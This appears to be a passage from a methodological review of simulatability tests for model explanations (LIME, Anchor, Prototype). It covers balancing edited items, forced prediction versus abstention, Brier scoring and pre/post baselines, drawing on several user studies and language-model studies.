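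To check the matching, the designer can train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell changed items from unchanged ones using only edit count, fluency and position. It should score about 50% on items that were not used to train it. The final 32 items are too few for this check, since random guessing would get 20 or more right about one time in ten. With 1,000 candidate items, random guessing would rarely score above 53%. The designer should leave the words themselves and the names of the edited features out of the classifier's inputs, because explanations are supposed to teach which words and features matter to the model, and matching on them would remove that from the test.

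Matching also can't stop participants from judging the edited text themselves instead of predicting the model. If "dull" has replaced "gripping", participants can guess that the output turned negative. This is like naming the true label of an unedited input, but it is harder to balance because an edited sentence has no recorded label. The designer can ask a separate group to label the edited versions, then choose items so that the model agrees with those labels half the time.

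### Two edited reviews

In one of the two text items that Hase and Bansal discuss in detail, the model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the output was still positive. Before participants saw explanations, 3 of 6 responses to this item were right, compared with 5 of 6 with LIME or Prototype explanations.

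Both explanations pointed to the right answer. In LIME's list, "funny", "moment" and the baseline added up to 1.04, and the only notable negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, which gave little reason to expect a change. The Prototype explanation showed a review that called a film not great "but" perfectly acceptable, and marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two reviews similar. The edit also kept both of these words.

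Still, the right answer here was "same as before", so explanations that only made people trust the model's first answer more would have produced the same improvement. Two extra correct responses on one item can't show whether people got better at predicting the model or just repeated its first answer more often. A 50/50 split helps tell these apart, because people who repeat the first answer more often lose on the changed items what they gain on the unchanged ones.

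The explanations failed on one item, the "bittersweet" review, where the output went from positive to negative. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed "rich with human events" to "vibrant with devoid events". LIME's five listed words included all three replaced words, but none of the five had a weight as large as 0.04. The baseline was 0.91, so the estimate would still be above 0.83 without those three words. A participant who read the display perfectly would have wrongly predicted "positive". Anchor's rule was that the output is very probably positive when "bittersweet" is present, so it did not apply to the edited review.

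Edit size helps people guess on average, but it would have misled them on both items. Replacing four words left the first output unchanged, while replacing three flipped the second.

### Edits that no one would write

Hase and Bansal concede that their edited reviews regularly contain word choices that no real review would, such as "devoid events", and that realistic edits are especially hard to make when the edit has to change the model's output. They kept these inputs because a model will still handle them in some way, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour.

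That is a good answer for someone who wants to know how a model might fail or how an attacker might fool it, but a weaker one for someone who will use the model on ordinary reviews. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model's output on an input unlike its training data may partly reflect tendencies it did not learn from that data, and that explanations built from such inputs are not what people expect an explanation to be. LIME builds its explanations from reviews with words missing, so a participant could learn from LIME how the model treats broken text, apply this correctly to more broken text, and still know little about how the model treats real reviews.

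Random edits to tabular data can be just as odd. For example, an edit might change a person's sex to female but leave "husband" in the record, a combination that matches nobody in the census.

### Taking the edited version from real data

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how well language models' explanations of their own answers help other language models predict them. They used real records instead of invented ones. After sorting numerical values into bands, they looked for pairs of records that differed in at most two features, and used one as the edited version of the other. They also show that a program that changes one concept at a time can produce implausible or impossible records, such as an employee who became an executive on less than $3,000 a month, or a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

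Real records come with true labels, and Mayne and colleagues made sure that each group of similar records contained a mix of them. This balances the true labels but not the model's outputs, which can be very different. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-0.6B, gave almost the same answer throughout a dataset, so guessing "same as before" would nearly always have been right. The language models predicting its answers averaged 65.73% accuracy without explanations and 69.51% with them, and always guessing "same as before" would probably have beaten both.

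Those predictors tended to expect changes that did not happen. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues interpret this drop as explanations correcting an error, and the predictions did improve. But telling the predictors that the model seldom changes its answer might have improved them as much. If half of the outputs had changed, a general shift towards predicting "same" would not have raised accuracy, and any remaining gain would have come from knowing which answers change.

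A designer can keep using real records by running the model on every similar record and sampling so that half change the output. The designer will have to drop some originals, because a record with only ten or so close neighbours may have none that change the output. It also helps to fix the permitted distance in advance. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of features that could differ from one to three and then to five, explanations closed less of the gap to perfect prediction each time.

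### Questions written by language models or by rule

For language models that answer questions, the edited input is usually a follow-up question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had language models read an explanation and write questions that it seemed to answer. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. This explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is. Questions written this way were more varied than those from Polyjuice, a program that edits the original question without using the explanation.

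Chen and colleagues scored only questions for which the explanation implied an answer, and they describe no control on how often the model's answer stayed the same. Their questions also depend on the explanation, so two explanations of the same answer get different questions, and one may score higher because its questions were easier. Hase and Bansal's random edits don't depend on the explanation, so one set can be used to test every explanation method. Questions can also require information that the explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a person has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

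Hong and Roth compared questions from language models with questions made by linguistic rules, and measured how often the answer changed for each kind:

| How the follow-up question was made | Answer changed | Score for "same as before" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one or two relevant facts | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Moving along a scale, such as "all" to "some" | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Replacing the key term with a synonym or a broader term | 40.1% | 59.9% |
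| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Reversing an assumption with an "if" clause | 53.4% | 46.6% |

They reported these rates but did not balance them. In an equal mix of the seven kinds, always guessing "same as before" would score 54%, which is close to even. But the same guess would score up to 65% on one kind and less than 50% on another, which makes it hard to compare the kinds with one another, as Hong and Roth set out to do. Their human participants were most often right on the three kinds whose answers changed least. The last row also shows that a designer has to run the model to find out whether an edit changes its answer. GPT-4 had instructions to write those questions so that the original answer would reverse, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would still stick out of the sea if the water were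 4,000 metres higher, but the answers changed only about half the time.

When answers are free text, guessing "same as before" is much less useful, and people are more likely to rely on other guesses. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the follow-up is another human-written question about the same passage, taken from a reading-comprehension dataset. Two questions about a passage rarely share an answer, unless the passage answers neither, so the obvious guess is that the model will give the correct answer, which people can look up in the passage. The study therefore needs a balance between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) covers longer outputs, such as news summaries, whose exact wording nobody could predict. A designer could ask whether the summary will mention a certain event,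 and choose documents so that half of the summaries do. Chen and colleagues suggest having people pick the model's real output from a set that includes fake ones.

### Correcting the score instead of the sample

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, leave the shares uneven and change the scoring. They insert cues into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and a second language model predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. One set of cues flipped the answers of the model gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time and another set 16%, so "same as before" would score 65% and 84%. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, which is

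G-mean = √(share of changed answers predicted × share of unchanged answers predicted).

"Same as before" catches none of the changed answers, so its G-mean is 0. Tossing a coin gives 50%.

This works well with 2,000 test questions and a language model as the predictor. With human participants, 32 items at a 16% rate would include only about five changed answers, and a single response would move the share correct on those items by 20 points. Sampling so that half the items change the answer makes better use of participants' time, because the same 32 items would include 16 changed answers.

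For their other experiments, Hase and Potts had a language model write the follow-up questions and tried to keep only those on which the model being explained and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. The predictor then can't succeed by giving its own answer. But with two options, a predictor told about this selection could succeed by choosing the option it would otherwise reject. Participants who know how the researchers chose the items could do the same, so an even split of agreements and disagreements would be safer.

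Language models may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, a problem that Hase and Bansal's classifiers did not have. Two runs of gpt-oss-120b on an unedited question disagreed 4% of the time. If 12% of edits appear to change the answer, up to a third of those changes may be due to chance. Sampling for changed answers puts all of these chance changes in one half of the test, and no explanation could help anyone predict them. Designers should run the model several times on both versions of each question and keep only the items where each version gets the same answer every time.

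## Requiring a prediction on every item

Balancing a test works only if participants answer every item. Suppose a 32-item test contains 16 model errors and participants may skip items. If a participant answers only the 12 reviews that look easiest, and the model is right on 9 of those, naming the true label scores 75% on the answered items instead of 50%. Forced prediction prevents this. The test program accepts only the two class names and does not move on until the participant picks one, and the researchers ask unsure participants to choose the more likely output.

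If participants may skip items, a study has to report both coverage and precision. For someone who answers A of n items and gets R of them right,

coverage = A/n and precision = R/A.

Multiplying the two gives R/n, the share of all items that the participant predicted correctly. A study that looks only at precision favours explanations that apply to few inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) that a rule can be perfectly precise and still useless if only the input it explains meets it. A nine-condition rule in their later paper, *Anchors* (2018), comes close to this. It predicts an income above $50,000 for white American husbands aged 29 to 37 who finished high school, have blue-collar jobs and meet a few other requirements. A participant who learned this rule and skipped everyone else would rarely answer, though nearly all their answers would be right.

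### The Anchor user study

*Anchors* includes a user study comparing LIME's lists of weights with Anchor's rules. When a rule applies, the model should give the same output at least 95% of the time.

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They looked through 10 of a model's outputs without explanations, then saw one explanation, then two. After each of these three steps, they predicted the model's output for 10 random test inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to predict only when they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. Each participant did this for the income data and for data on released prisoners, where the model predicts whether a person will be re-arrested. They saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other.

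The first two columns of numbers below are the published results for one explanation. The last column shows the same results rescored as if participants had tossed a coin for every item they skipped.

| Data | Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Score with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 54% |
| Income | LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 66% |
| Income | Anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 72% |
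| Recidivism | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Recidivism | LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 77% |
| Recidivism | Anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 62% |

The formula for the last column is

score = coverage × precision + (1 − coverage) × ½.

For Anchor on the recidivism data, this is 0.246 × 97.8 + 0.754 × 50, or about 62%. Despite Anchor's near-perfect precision, that is 9 points below the score of people who saw no explanation, because they answered many more items. On the income data, Anchor remains the best of the three, but its lead over LIME shrinks from 32 points to about 5.

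With a second explanation, the ranking of LIME and Anchor reverses on both datasets. LIME scores 81% to Anchor's 73% on the income data, and Anchor scores 71% to LIME's 64% on the recidivism data. Each figure comes from only about 13 people, so some of the reversal is probably noise. When Hase and Bansal later required a prediction on every item, Anchor's gains were too small to be conclusive on either of their datasets.

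### How far to trust the rescoring

The rescored figures rest on three assumptions, and none of them is safe.

The calculation multiplies two averages, coverage and precision. If 13 people were each asked for 10 predictions about the recidivism data after seeing an anchor, a coverage of 24.6% means 32 answers out of 130. No whole number of right answers out of 32 gives a precision of 97.8%, so the published figure is presumably an average of each person's own precision. In such an average, someone who answered one item counts as much as someone who answered eight. Suppose one participant answers 8 of 10 items and gets 4 right, while another answers a single item correctly. Their average coverage is 45% and their average precision 75%, so the formula gives 61%. Scoring each participant separately and averaging the scores gives 52.5%. Avoiding this error requires the individual answers, which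 readers of a published table don't have.

Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the test inputs at random instead of balancing them, so participants may have gotten some answers right by naming the likely true label. That would affect every row of the table, though not necessarily equally.

The most doubtful assumption is that people who skipped an item knew nothing about it. Seeing one anchor presumably didn't make participants forget whatever had let them answer 63.5% of the recidivism items beforehand. More likely, it gave them a stricter idea of what "very confident" meant. If they would have been right on 62% of the items they skipped, Anchor would have matched the score without explanations. So Anchor's score of 62% in the table is not evidence that anchors make people worse at predicting a model, but it does show how little we can infer from a precision of 97.8% about the three quarters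 of the items that participants skipped.

Participants also answered more items than a typical anchor covers. In simulations with three kinds of model, Ribeiro and colleagues found that one anchor applied on average to between 1.1% and 6.8% of the recidivism test records. Unless participants saw unusually broad rules, they must have based many of their confident answers on something other than the rule.

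Educational testers have studied the same problem for decades, because treating skipped items as coin flips is equivalent to a common way of marking exams. Formula scoring takes points off for wrong answers and none for "don't know". Its general form, as *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* gives it, is S = C − W/D, where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of wrong options per question. On a two-option test, D is 1 and the score is simply right minus wrong. With U for the number of skipped items, n = C + W + U, so

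(C − W)/n = 2 × (C + U/2)/n − 1.

The score with coin flips is (C + U/2)/n. The two methods therefore always rank participants in the same order, and any bias in formula scoring also affects the table above.

There is good evidence of such a bias. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 Dutch medical students whose schools replaced a formula-scored test with one that required an answer to every question. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one, so their old scores had evidently understated what they knew. The effect was strongest among first-year students. By the fifth year it was about half as large and had reversed in some subgroups.

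*An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, by contrast, reports little sign of partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. People who first chose that option and then had to give their best guess did no better than chance. But someone who can't name a minister has little information to reason from, whereas participants in a simulation test can read the review or look at the person's record. They are closer to the medical students, so a coin flip probably understates what they would have scored if forced to answer.

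### Counting "I don't know" as wrong

Some researchers may prefer to give no credit for a skipped item, which makes the score coverage × precision. This removes the advantage of narrow explanations but rewards participants for answering more items, even if they are no more accurate. A participant who would be right 70% of the time whichever items they answered would score 42% by answering 60% of the items and 66.5% by answering 95%. If an explanation caused that increase only by making them more confident, the 24.5-point gain would make it appear to have taught them about the model.

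McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, found this problem in two autism questionnaires given to 396 school staff. Average scores were 54% and 87% when "don't know" was scored as wrong, and 60% and 89% when it was replaced with random answers. They also calculated each person's guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong, "don't know" and missing answers. This rate predicted people's scores better than their profession, qualifications or experience did.

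On one of the questionnaires, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about autism also guessed more. An explanation of a model could easily have the same effect, because people who have just read a clear and plausible account of how a classifier works will probably feel better able to predict it, whether or not they are. A pre/post design does not remove this bias, because the change in confidence happens between the two rounds.

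### What forced answers cost

The main drawback of forced prediction is noise. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, measured it in a randomised experiment with 337 radiology residents, who took half of a true/false test with a "don't know" option and the other half without. Scores on the forced half were less reliable, with an average reliability of 0.62 compared with 0.74. For nine of the ten groups of residents, the forced test, which had about 100 questions, would have needed between 33 and 230 more to be as reliable as the other. But scores on the half with the option partly reflected residents' tendency to choose "don't know", which the test was not meant to measure. Among residents with the same length of training, this tendency explained 8% of the variation in those scores, in addition to the 27% explained by knowledge as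 measured by the forced half.

In a simulation test, the noise from guessing is easy to estimate. A participant who knows 20 of 32 outputs and guesses the other 12 will score 26 on average, with a standard deviation of √(12 × ¼), or about 1.7 items. That is more than 5 percentage points for one person, but the average over 30 such people would vary by only about 1 point. Recruiting more people reduces this noise but not the bias that arises when an explanation makes everyone bolder or more cautious about answering. This is the best argument for forcing answers in a study that compares averages. Ravesloot and colleagues had a harder task because they needed a reliable score for each resident.

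Researchers who study perception face the same choice. In their standard forced-choice task, an observer sees two displays and has to say which one contained, for example, a faint light. *Are you sure?* calls forced choice the gold standard because it removes the effect of the observer's criterion, meaning how sure they want to be before they report seeing something. But half of all blind guesses are right, so researchers need about twice as many trials as when observers answer yes or no.

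Requiring a prediction about a model gives less protection against bias than a forced-choice task, because participants see one input and choose between two labels. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* classes such tasks separately from forced choice. Participants can still favour one label, especially when unsure. Suppose a participant knows 60% of the outputs and answers "positive" for the rest. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative outputs, they score 100% on the positive ones and 60% on the negative ones. Their average is 80%, the same as with unbiased guessing. On an ordinary sample in which 70% of the outputs are positive, they would score 88%. Balancing the items therefore keeps this bias from changing the overall score, but the bias still distorts the accuracy for each class.

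A designer could use true forced choice by showing participants two reviews, one the model labelled positive and one it labelled negative, and asking which is which. Participants could then no longer favour "positive", but they might favour the review on the left, so the program should randomise their positions. Each answer uses two reviews, and participants compare inputs instead of predicting a single output, which is further from how people use a model.

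In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017), García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object to forcing answers even in perception research. They argue that undecided observers do not guess evenly between the two options, so researchers can't separate what the observers perceived from how they guessed. They recommend adding a third response, "undecided", and using a statistical model in which observers are undecided whenever the difference they perceive falls between two boundaries. In their simulations, allowing three responses gave more accurate estimates of the model's parameters than allowing two. But the third response is useful only because the analysis estimates each observer's boundaries, which takes many trials at known levels of difficulty. A participant who predicts 32 outputs provides far too little data for this.

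### The case for letting people abstain

The better objection to forced prediction is that people who use a model seldom have to predict its output. A loan officer who can't tell what the system will do with an application can run it and see, or ask a colleague. The harm comes from confident mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who are consistently sure of a model's output but often wrong can hardly be said to understand the model.

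Another part of their study shows that a forced score can hide differences in coverage and precision. Participants predicted how a model would answer questions about a picture, with five possible answers, so a blind guess would be right 20% of the time. For the first of two pictures, LIME raised coverage from 39.8% to 71.5% but lowered precision from 61.5% to 57.5%. With anchors, coverage was 31.9% and precision was 93.0%. The next table gives the corresponding results per 100 questions, and the same caution about multiplying averages applies.

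| Explanation | Confident mistakes | Score with blind guesses for skipped items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 37% |
| LIME | 30 | 47% |
| Anchor | 2 | 43% |

LIME scores highest in the last column, but it doubled the number of confident mistakes. Anchors would be better for anyone who intends to act on their predictions.

Understanding an explanation includes knowing when it applies. The anchor for the "bittersweet" review did not apply to an edited version without that word, and a participant who noticed this had understood the anchor correctly. When every item requires a prediction, that participant has the same expected score as someone who ignored the anchor and guessed.

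Chen and colleagues use this idea in their scoring. They ask people whether an explanation of one answer logically implies an answer to a new question. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks. People may fill gaps with common knowledge, but they must follow the explanation wherever it is relevant, even if it is false. If the explanation doesn't imply an answer, the researchers call the question "unsimulatable" and exclude it. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's.

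Requiring a prediction on every item encourages people to substitute their own answer when the explanation gives none. Letting them make no prediction in those cases keeps them from doing this. It also separates good explanations from bad ones. When Chen and colleagues made a language model justify answers it had rejected, precision was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for explanations of the answers it had chosen.

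However, many questions are left out. With questions from a mix of two language models, 58.7% were simulatable on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and 78.5% on a task of choosing the better of two replies. Chen and colleagues also report generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions, but it doesn't measure the share of questions that are simulatable. Suppose one explanation lets people predict the model's answers to 2 of 10 questions, both correctly, while another lets them predict 9, with 8 correct. The first has the higher precision, 100% against 89%, and can match the second on generality if its two questions are different enough. If people guessed on the remaining questions, they would average 6 correct predictions out of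 10 with the first explanation and 8.5 with the second.

People also disagree about what an explanation implies. One model's explanation compared average lifespans to conclude that a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this settled whether turtles outlive sharks, because the same comparison would apply, and others thought it didn't, because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. Even after annotators had passed an 11-question qualifying exam, Cohen's kappa between them was 0.504 on StrategyQA and only 0.265 on the other task, so the decision to leave a question out depends heavily on who makes it.

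When the model produces free text, people can also hedge without skipping any items. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* lets a person predict a set of possible outputs and counts the prediction as correct if the set includes the model's actual output. Someone who predicted almost any output would have perfect precision, so the method counts an input as simulatable only if the explanation greatly narrows the set.

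### Forced answers with a measure of confidence

The talk slides by Hase and Bansal mention penalising abstention as an alternative to forcing a prediction. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns s points. A participant who thinks their answer has probability p of being right expects p points from giving it, so they should answer whenever p is greater than s. With s = 0.8, they should answer only when they are more than 80% sure. This replaces the vague instruction to be "very confident" with a threshold that is the same before and after participants see explanations.

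People do not follow such incentives exactly. On the radiology test, a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost one, so answering never lowered a resident's expected score, and even slight knowledge raised it. Residents still chose "don't know" on 26% of the items in one group and 30% in the other. Requiring an answer and then asking for a confidence rating does not depend on how well people work out the incentives. McMahon and colleagues recommend this method for measuring both knowledge and people's awareness of it.

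*Keeping Parts Honest* combines the two by having participants choose a bird in every trial and rate their confidence on a four-point scale from "Not confident at all" to "Completely confident". For the paper's own method, mean confidence was 2.95 for right answers and 2.32 for wrong ones, so participants had some sense of when they were right. But these averages don't show whether participants were overconfident, because "completely confident" does not correspond to any particular share of right answers. Asking for a probability from 50% to 100% solves this, since people who say 80% should be right on 80% of those items.

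To reward honest probabilities, researchers use a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If a participant reports a probability r that the output is "positive", the penalty is (1 − r)² when it is positive and r² when it is negative. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect these penalties:

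- for reporting 0.7, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- for reporting 1.0, 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30
- for reporting 0.5, 0.25 whatever happens

If a person believes the probability is q and reports r, the expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r = q. A penalty equal to the distance between the report and the truth would not be proper, because it would encourage participants to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

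The Brier score also rewards participants for knowing when an explanation applies. Suppose one participant is correctly certain of a quarter of the outputs and can only guess the rest at 50%, while another is 62.5% sure of every output and is right that often. Both have an average simulation accuracy of 62.5%, but the first has a mean penalty of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and the second has one of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Anchors are supposed to help people know when an explanation applies, and forced accuracy alone would not measure that advantage.

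Participants need practice with a rule like this, and caution can still affect the confidence they report. Van Wijk and colleagues mention a similar problem with certainty-based marking, an exam method that adjusts the marks for each answer according to the student's stated confidence. Risk-averse students tend to understate their confidence in answers that are very likely right. Forced accuracy does not depend on how people report their confidence, so the Brier score should supplement it.

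Confidence ratings also make it possible to draw the whole trade-off between coverage and precision. The researcher sorts the predictions from most to least confident and calculates both figures at each cut-off. An invented participant with 32 items might produce the following:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Coverage down to this level | Precision down to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
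| 90% or more | 8 | 8 | 25% | 100% |
| 70% to 89% | 8 | 6 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 50% to 69% | 16 | 8 | 100% | 68.75% |

The last row gives the ordinary simulation accuracy under forced prediction. With a curve like this for each explanation method, a reader can compare precision at equal coverage instead of comparing one method at 89% coverage with another at 43%.

Such curves are less reliable when a researcher has to invent the rule for when people skip items. In *Nothing Else Matters*, simulated users applied a LIME explanation only to inputs within a certain distance of the one it explained, and anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. In *Anchors*, simulated users applied a LIME explanation when LIME's estimate for the new input was far enough from one half, which worked better than distance. With this rule, at equal precision, LIME covered more of the income data than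 Anchor did (20.2% against 9.7% for one of the models) and less of a set of loan records (9.1% against 28.4%). Ribeiro and colleagues found no clear winner and note that real users could not have set the thresholds so well.

Researchers who also want to observe real decisions to abstain can ask people to make them after the forced answers. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a general-knowledge test, the Quantity–Accuracy Profile, that works this way. People first choose one of five answers to every question and rate their confidence from 20%, which is chance, to 100%. They then see their answers again without the ratings and decide whether to report or withhold each one. In a simulation test, the first pass would measure accuracy unaffected by caution, and the second would measure coverage and precision for the same predictions. The second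 pass may not add much, since *Conversational pragmatics* found correlations of 0.80 to 0.82 between people's confidence in an answer and their decision to report it. For a short study, the forced answer and the rating are probably enough.

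## Measuring accuracy before explanations are shown

Participants often score well above 50% even on balanced items, so a study needs to measure baseline simulation accuracy under the same conditions without the explanations. Many studies lack this baseline. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on image heatmaps, found that only 55.9% of studies included a condition without explanations.

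### What the baseline has to hold fixed

Ideally, the same participants study the same examples and answer the same question about the same test items before and after explanations are shown, so that only the explanation is new. If anything else changes, its effect will be included in the apparent gain.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models, standing in for human readers, to judge how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. With only the forecast and its input data, the judges chose the right one of four error ranges 35.8% of the time. They scored 39.2% when they also had a written explanation and the statistics it drew on, and 41.7% when they had the statistics without the explanation. Only the comparison between the last two scores tests the explanation, because both groups of judges had the same data. The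 3.4-point gain from the first score to the second could come from the added statistics. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The question also has to stay the same in both rounds. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts without explanations, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. If they took both requests literally, they gave their own opinion of each text in the first round and a prediction about the model in the second. Some of the change in accuracy would then come from the new question.

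### How much people learn from examples alone

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how much people learn from examples separately from how much explanations help. They recruited 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures, and collected 28,000 responses. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 training pictures and 50 test pictures. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possible ones. After each training picture, some workers learned whether the model had been right or what it had answered, while others saw the same pictures without this feedback.

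| | Predicting whether the model is right | Predicting its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common response | 58.29% | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback on 50 pictures | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Gain from feedback (points) | 13.09 | 29.84 |

In the second column, the most common response is the model's usual answer to each question. For "Is it raining?", that answer was "no", almost regardless of the picture. Someone who learned only these usual answers would improve from 21.27% to 31.43%, so about 10 of the 29.84 points could come from a guessing strategy that workers without feedback could not discover. The other 20 points require more specific knowledge, such as the model's habit of naming the dominant colour in a picture when asked about a small object.

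The explanations were bars showing the model's confidence in its top answers, maps of the words and image regions it attended to, and heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions that most influenced an answer. Workers who got feedback and explanations did not do significantly better than those who got feedback alone. Explanations also made no significant difference when workers saw them only during training, or when workers without feedback saw them only during the test. If Chandrasekaran and colleagues had compared workers who got feedback and explanations with workers who got neither, they would have found gains of roughly 13 and 30 points and might have attributed them to the explanations.

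The evidence that explanations added nothing is weaker than the evidence that feedback helped. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on this research, describes assigning two people to each of seven questions in each condition, or 14 people per condition. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of 14 has a standard error of 3.8 points, and a study of that size would usually fail to detect a five-point benefit.

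The earlier report also shows that the arrangement of the examples matters. Some workers trained on montages of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer. They guessed that answer 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for workers who saw one picture at a time. On new single pictures, however, the montage group scored 41.6% and the single-picture group scored 51.1%. The montages made the shared answer easy to spot but apparently distracted people from the details of each picture. A baseline group should therefore see the examples in the same arrangement as the group with explanations.

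Hase and Bansal write that no earlier evaluation had compared the same examples with and without explanations. The workers who received only feedback seem to have already provided that comparison, though with different people in each condition. Hase and Bansal added a baseline from the same people who saw the explanations.

### What comparing people with themselves removes

In a pre/post design, every participant supplies their own baseline. Let p stand for how well a participant predicts the model from the examples alone and d for how easy the items are. Let e be the effect of the explanations, and t any change that a second round would bring without them. Then, roughly,

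score before = p + d

score after = p + d + t + e

change = t + e.

Subtracting one score from the other removes both p and d. This is an advantage in a small study. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the average scores of two random groups of 16 has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is as large as many of the gains researchers hope to detect. Hase and Bansal counted only items that a participant had answered in both rounds, so d cancels even for people who left early. Hong and Roth modelled their two-phase experiment on this design.

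The change still includes t. Hase and Bansal in effect assume that t is zero when they call any improvement in the second round "attributable only to the addition of explanations".

### What else changes between the rounds

*Treating Target Behaviors of Autistic Individuals With Applied Behavior Analysis*, which measured the same children repeatedly, lists the usual threats to such comparisons, including outside events, bodily changes such as tiredness, the effect of having taken the test before, and the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average. *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* reports that some researchers consider a one-group design uninterpretable for reasons like these. That is too harsh for a test that people finish in one sitting, since outside events have little time to affect scores, but the other threats remain.

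Practice is the most obvious reason, apart from the explanations, that accuracy could rise in the second round. By the second round of the forward test, participants had already tried every test item and knew which ones had puzzled them. Someone who had hesitated over reviews containing "but" could check the 16 examples to see how the model handled that word, with or without an explanation. Participants also had a second chance to memorise the examples. In the counterfactual test, they tried the same 32 edited inputs again.

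In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (November 2026), students studied Gauss's law with one of two kinds of worked example or with a lecture script. All three groups did better when they answered the same questions again about 45 minutes later, and the improvement did not differ reliably between them. The paper cautions that repeated testing may account for some of the improvement. A study of only one kind of worked example would have found a clear gain but could not have shown that the lecture script did about as well.

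Fatigue has the opposite effect and can hide a real benefit. *CoAX* (2026) had 335 people predict a classifier's outputs in two sessions, lasting about 35 minutes in all. Random answering best described 14.3% of participants in one session and 14.0% in the other, so there was no sign that people gave up as they went along, though they might in a longer test.

Hase and Bansal's own results give a rough idea of the size of t, because participants went through the same two rounds whichever explanation they saw. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

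| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| Average | +0.2 | +6.1 |

In the forward test, scores fell with three of the five explanation methods, so practice can't have added much unless fatigue or confusing explanations cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test, scores rose with all five. Perhaps all five helped, or perhaps people do better on a second attempt at the same edits. The only statistically significant gain in either test is Prototype's 9.53 points, and the other four methods gained 5.2 on average in the counterfactual test. If people would have gained 5.2 points on a second try without explanations, Prototype's explanations contributed about 4.3, well within the 8.55-point margin of error on its measured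 gain.

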